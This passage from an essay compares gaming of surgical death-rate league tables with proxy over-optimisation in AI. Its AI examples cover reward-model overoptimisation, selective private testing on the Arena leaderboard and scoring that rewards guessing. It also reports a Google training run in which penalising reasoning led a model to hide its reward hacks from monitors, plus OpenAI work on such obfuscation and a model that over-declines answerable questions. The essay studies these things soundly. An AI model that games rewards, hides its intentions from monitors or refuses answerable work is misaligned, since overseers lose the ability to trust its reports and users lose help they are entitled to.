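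El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimising a measure harder can make the expected true value fall without limit if the errors have the thickest tails for the worst options. This can happen even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the true value.

### What the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a measure that is perfectly accurate but includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. An optimiser that maximises only this measure will therefore keep taking resources from the omitted attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level.

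The equations in their example, which was about recommending online content, can also describe a hospital. Suppose the hospital has two kinds of measured work, such as surgical technique and prompt treatment, and two kinds of unmeasured work, such as deciding who needs surgery and caring for patients who don't have it. Welfare is the sum of the levels of all four kinds of work, and the sum of the squares of those levels can't exceed 100. The hospital starts with too little effort on the measured work and gradually moves resources towards it.

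| Level of each measured kind | Level of each unmeasured kind | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Measuring part of a hospital's work helps patients at first, because the hospital had been neglecting that part. After the halfway point, each gain in the score does more harm in the rest of its work than the gain is worth, and by the end patients are worse off than at the start.

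According to the theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any chosen level if four conditions hold. Welfare and resource use must both rise with every attribute. A large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to reduce welfare to the chosen level. The optimiser must also push the same proxy to its limit. If law or professional duty keeps the omitted attributes from falling very far, the loss may be small or zero.

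One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a properly weighted proxy is a gain in welfare. This is hard to enforce when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits.

People could also keep changing the proxy so that, at each step, it rewards the attributes that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources. In the table, they would reward the measured work until all four levels reach 5, and then stop. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can respond. The two remedies can be combined by repeatedly trading off the most and least valuable attributes while holding the rest fixed, which leads to the best possible outcome in the model. But somebody has to know how valuable each attribute is, including those that are hard to measure.

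### The curve that rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as proxies for it.

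They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Both raised the true reward at first and later lowered it, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, the true reward R fits these curves:

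best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true reward began to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model.

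Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since the true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the proxy learned from, but optimisation can push length far beyond that range. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

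An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little it takes to produce such a curve. A program gives one of three answers:

| Answer | How often | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and score is about 0.88, because the bad answer is rare. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average to 0.84, because the pick is usually the good answer. With 100 answers, the bad one appears 87% of the time and scores highest whenever it does, so average quality drops to 0.47.

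*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the goal, but only requires the correlation to hold under some ordinary "base" behaviour. The proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to worse true results than that behaviour did. In one of the paper's simulations, average vehicle speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove in an ordinary way. In that simulation and in three others, of a pandemic, blood sugar control and language model training, the correlation broke down under optimisation and the true results ended up worse than under the base behaviour.

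They propose penalising departures from the base behaviour, both in the system's individual actions and in the situations it gets into. They prove that this guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy instead. Under its assumptions, optimising the repaired proxy can't give worse results than the reference behaviour.

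Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and more comparisons raise it very slowly. If every answer were relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 37%.

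Experimental results over that range came close to the predicted shape, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. Aouad and colleagues found the best stopping point by checking the true reward, which they could measure because a large model again stood in for people. A developer or a health department would need an independent measure of the goal to know when to stop.

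Optimising a proxy reward doesn't always improve the true reward, even at first. In a training experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. The failure can also be hard to notice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that large models rarely collapse completely and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

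### Which results apply to hospitals?

Regressional failure affects every league table, since it only requires someone to pick the top name. The heavy-tailed theorems fit surgical death rates less well. A death rate can't fall below zero, so luck can lower the measured rate of a surgeon whose true rate is 3% by three points at most. Selection for large errors is also limited because patients can't choose from thousands of surgeons. New York evaluated a little over 140, and in the heavy-tailed example, choosing the top one in 160 gave an average true value of 0.92 when the best possible was 0.96.

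Measured and unmeasured work compete for hospital staff's time, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but the staff care about more than the score. Suppose the staff in the invented hospital value unmeasured work w times as much as measured work. They will stop moving resources when the level of unmeasured work is w times that of measured work. Patients end up better off than at the start if w is more than one-seventh.

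That margin is so wide only because the hospital began by badly neglecting the measured work. If it had begun with the best mix, any w below 1 would have made patients worse off.

The most alarming results apply only to optimisers much stronger than surgeons. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. When the agent's ability is limited, optimising even a proxy with little information can improve on the status quo. Surgeons are much closer to the limited agent because they have only a few ways to change their scores.

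A bad rating can do harm even when people have limited ability to optimise it. In the language model experiments, optimisation mostly helped first and did harm later, but a surgeon can start with the harmful step, by refusing a severely ill patient who needs the operation. Manheim suggests using a metric to set a standard or provide a limited incentive, which would reduce the pressure to refuse such patients. But refusing is so easy that even a small incentive could lead surgeons to do it.

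## Do AI systems go wrong in the same way when a metric is optimised?

Several of the problems with published heart surgery death rates have counterparts in AI, though the incentive is sometimes reversed. Surgeons can lower their death rates by turning down hard cases, whereas a language model scores best on most tests by attempting every question. The resemblance is closest when companies compete in a public ranking, because people are then responding to a published score, as the surgeons were.

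### Choosing which results count

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their scores, Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

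A model that leads its rival by 17 points should win about 52% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

Companies can test several private versions of a model on the site and release only the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta ran its tests shortly before it released Llama 4.

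The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, as it is for the surgeon at the top of a league table. Researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can gain from luck alone by submitting several identical copies and keeping the best score. With margins of about 21 points on each score, it would gain about 6 points on average with two copies and about 21 with 27 copies.

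The two sides disagree more seriously about how much private testing raises a model's score in practice. Singh's team simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is reasonable for the effect of luck alone.

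Versions that really differ can gain more. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps companies find their best model, but the version that voters like best may not be the most accurate or useful. If a version wins because it is pleasant to read, fresh votes from people with the same tastes won't reveal the problem.

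Companies can also train on the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model. The researchers had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena itself. As with death rates before publication, that correlation may not hold once people optimise the measure.

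Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions and see the results confidentially, but it now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes dilute the effect of luck, but remove it completely only if the site discards the old ones. If it keeps them, an exaggeration of 11 points based on 3,000 votes would still be nearly 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes.

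Singh's team had asked for more, including that Arena publish the score of every version tested and set a strict public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Both parties have an interest in the dispute, because several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Meta was like a surgeon who practises under 27 names and publishes the results of only one. This selective publication harms rivals with a single entry and people who choose a model by its rank, but it doesn't deny anyone treatment, as turning patients away does.

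### Why a model is better off guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that guessing therefore never lowers a model's score. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none. A model asked for a stranger's birthday will score higher on average if it names a date, even though it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

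Of ten widely used tests examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show what such scoring hides.

| Result (%) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
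|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy than the newer model. For every hundred questions, it gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If the scoring deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would lose its lead.

Surgeons can lower their published death rates by declining high-risk patients. A model scored on accuracy has the opposite incentive, because declining a question counts as a failure. If the score were instead the share of attempted questions answered correctly, the model would also have an incentive to decline hard cases.

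Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on 10 of them, 80% on another 40, and 20% on the remaining 50. The table shows how many it should answer to get the best result on each score.

| Score | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 100 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Right answers as a share of those attempted | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
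| Right answers minus wrong answers | 50 | 41.9 | 8.1 |

The last score is one case of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. This works like the total-effect reward for surgeons: it adds up the gains from answering, compared with saying nothing.

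Telling a model that wrong answers are penalised may not stop it from guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. One version of the instructions said that a wrong answer would lose 100 points, so a model should have declined to answer unless it was more than 99% sure. The models almost never declined. Penalties had a clearer effect when they were part of training. On logic puzzles, models trained with large penalties declined more often than those trained with small ones.

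A model can also become too cautious. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on a set that included questions with no valid answer among the options. ChatGPT Astra had the best results, but it declined 63% of the questions that did have a valid answer. It could rank very differently on a test where nearly every question has a valid answer.

Users also cannot rely on a model's tone to tell when it is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest.

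Scoring isn't the only cause of invented facts. Kalai's team also show that a model trained only to imitate text will make errors even if all the text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use test scores to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. The incentive to guess can be calculated from the scoring rule, but how much it contributes to real models' errors is much less certain. OpenAI's two models, for example, differ in more than how they respond to uncertainty.

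The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Test designers have been slow to act on it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examined four leading tests and found that none gave credit for declining to answer.

### When the record changes and the behaviour doesn't improve

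A "reward hack" is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. During a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

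During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning of Google's model, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

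In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards and didn't use for a released model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had described a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating.

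This resembles a hospital that improves its rating by changing what it records. But hospital staff decide what to write, and some of what they add is true. Training strengthens whatever reasoning avoids the penalty, so the model needn't plan to deceive.

Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. To confirm this, testers need to examine what models do as well as what they write, because Google's training run made the reasoning look better while the solutions got worse.

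### Spending in place of need, and clicks in place of value

A proxy can also fail before anyone tries to manipulate it. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that this assumption put Black patients at a disadvantage.

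Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

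The algorithm predicted spending well, so checking its accuracy against spending would not have exposed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with separate measures of health. (Dranove and colleagues also used past hospital spending as a measure of illness. Any racial bias in it would largely cancel out of their comparison if it stayed constant, because they looked at changes over time.)

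The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. It worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This reduction came from better predictions on past records, so it doesn't show that any patient's health improved. New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that it didn't rely on racial bias. In 2024, a federal rule required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

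*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* cites this algorithm and recommender systems as examples of how hard it is to choose what to optimise. Social media companies typically rank posts by engagement, meaning the likes, replies and viewing time they expect each post to produce. People often engage with things they value, but they also reply to things that make them angry.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with the posts the same user would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it might also have shown them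 fewer opposing views.

It is less clear how much engagement ranking changes people's attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change.

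Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Users who saw less hostility felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

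These two results can both be right. Switching to time order reduced uncivil content on Facebook, but it also increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources, so its effects may have offset each other. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts. The two-point shift they found is small, and their ten-day study was too short to show whether it lasts.

### Which lessons carry over

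If an AI system can pass cases on, its score should cover everyone affected. Suppose a customer-service assistant receives 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones, and can solve 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If it answers them all, it solves 845, a success rate of 84.5%. If it sends the hard ones to human staff, its own success rate rises to 95%. If the staff are overstretched and solve only 40% of the hard questions, the total solved falls to 785. If they solve 80%, it rises to 905. The assistant's rate is 95% either way, so it doesn't show whether customers were better off, just as a surgeon's mortality ratio doesn't show whether the refused patients lived.

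No published experiment seems to have switched a deployed assistant from one of these scores to the other and followed every customer, so the argument rests on the arithmetic and the surgical evidence.

Finding out what would have happened otherwise is easier with software than with surgery. A website can show two randomly chosen groups different rankings, as the Facebook experiment did, whereas a hospital can't ethically withhold operations at random from patients who clearly need them. Even a good experiment may miss effects that depend on the ranking changing for everyone at once. For example, if a whole site stopped promoting angry posts, writers might stop writing them.

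Public rankings of language models generally don't measure whether an answer was better than no answer. An Arena vote, for example, shows only which of two answers someone preferred. Risk-adjusted death rates similarly don't show whether patients did better with surgery than they would have without it.

The best evidence for rewarding totals comes from the training on logic puzzles, where penalties for wrong answers changed how often models declined to answer. Choosing the baseline is harder outside a puzzle, because "I don't know" may be harmless in a quiz but dangerous for someone who needs urgent medical advice and has nobody else to ask. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

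Developers have a strong reason to keep some measures out of training. Google's experience suggests that a model's reasoning is more informative when the reasoning is not penalised, and research on over-optimisation shows why a developer needs an independent measure to know when to stop optimising.

But a measure can become a target even if it isn't used in training. If a developer trains 20 models and releases the one that scores best on a separate honesty test, some of that model's score will come from luck or faults in the test. The same selection happens on leaderboards that allow private testing. Choosing among 20 finished models optimises for the test far less than adjusting one model after every answer, so a separate test should stay useful for longer than one used in training, if developers use it sparingly.

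Audits have found faults in the data and rules behind scores. Obermeyer's team compared spending with illness, and Singh's team submitted identical models to a leaderboard to see how much their scores would differ. The second method needs few resources and would work for many rankings. Arena now publishes its ranking code and some of its data, but outsiders still can't see the confidential results of private tests. An auditor of bypass surgery ratings had a similar problem when surgeons moved cases into another category.

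Automated graders need auditing too. Kalai's team note that several popular tests use a language model to mark the answers, and that this model may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. Training on such marks would reward bluffing even if the scoring rule gave full credit for honesty.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model rarely chooses its users. It can refuse a request or hand it to someone else, but it can't usually limit itself to users with easier requests. The most harmful response to surgical report cards, avoiding high-risk patients, therefore has a close counterpart only in AI systems that can decide which cases they handle. In the other examples, the developer chose which model to enter or which quantity to predict.

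Training also optimises the score directly, whereas a surgeon learns of a rating, cares about it to some degree and decides how to respond. Training changes a model towards whatever scored well, even if the model has no information about the score. A surgeon may perform 100 operations a year, while a developer can score millions of answers. Training can therefore find loopholes that nobody thought of, and the theory of over-optimisation applies more strongly to it than to surgeons.

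Faults are easier to investigate in software than in surgery. A developer can ask two versions of a model the same question a thousand times and go back to the earlier version if the new one is worse, which nobody can do with a patient. But a fault in one model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a patient refused by one surgeon may find another who will operate.

Surgeons also have professional motives that limit the damage. A model may not have equivalent motives, though developers try to train them in. OpenAI instructs its models to express uncertainty instead of confidently giving information that may be wrong, but training on a score that rewards guessing works against this instruction.

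The developers are more like the surgeons, because they have reputations and customers and can decide that a higher public score isn't worth the harm it would do. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini but made about a third as many errors.
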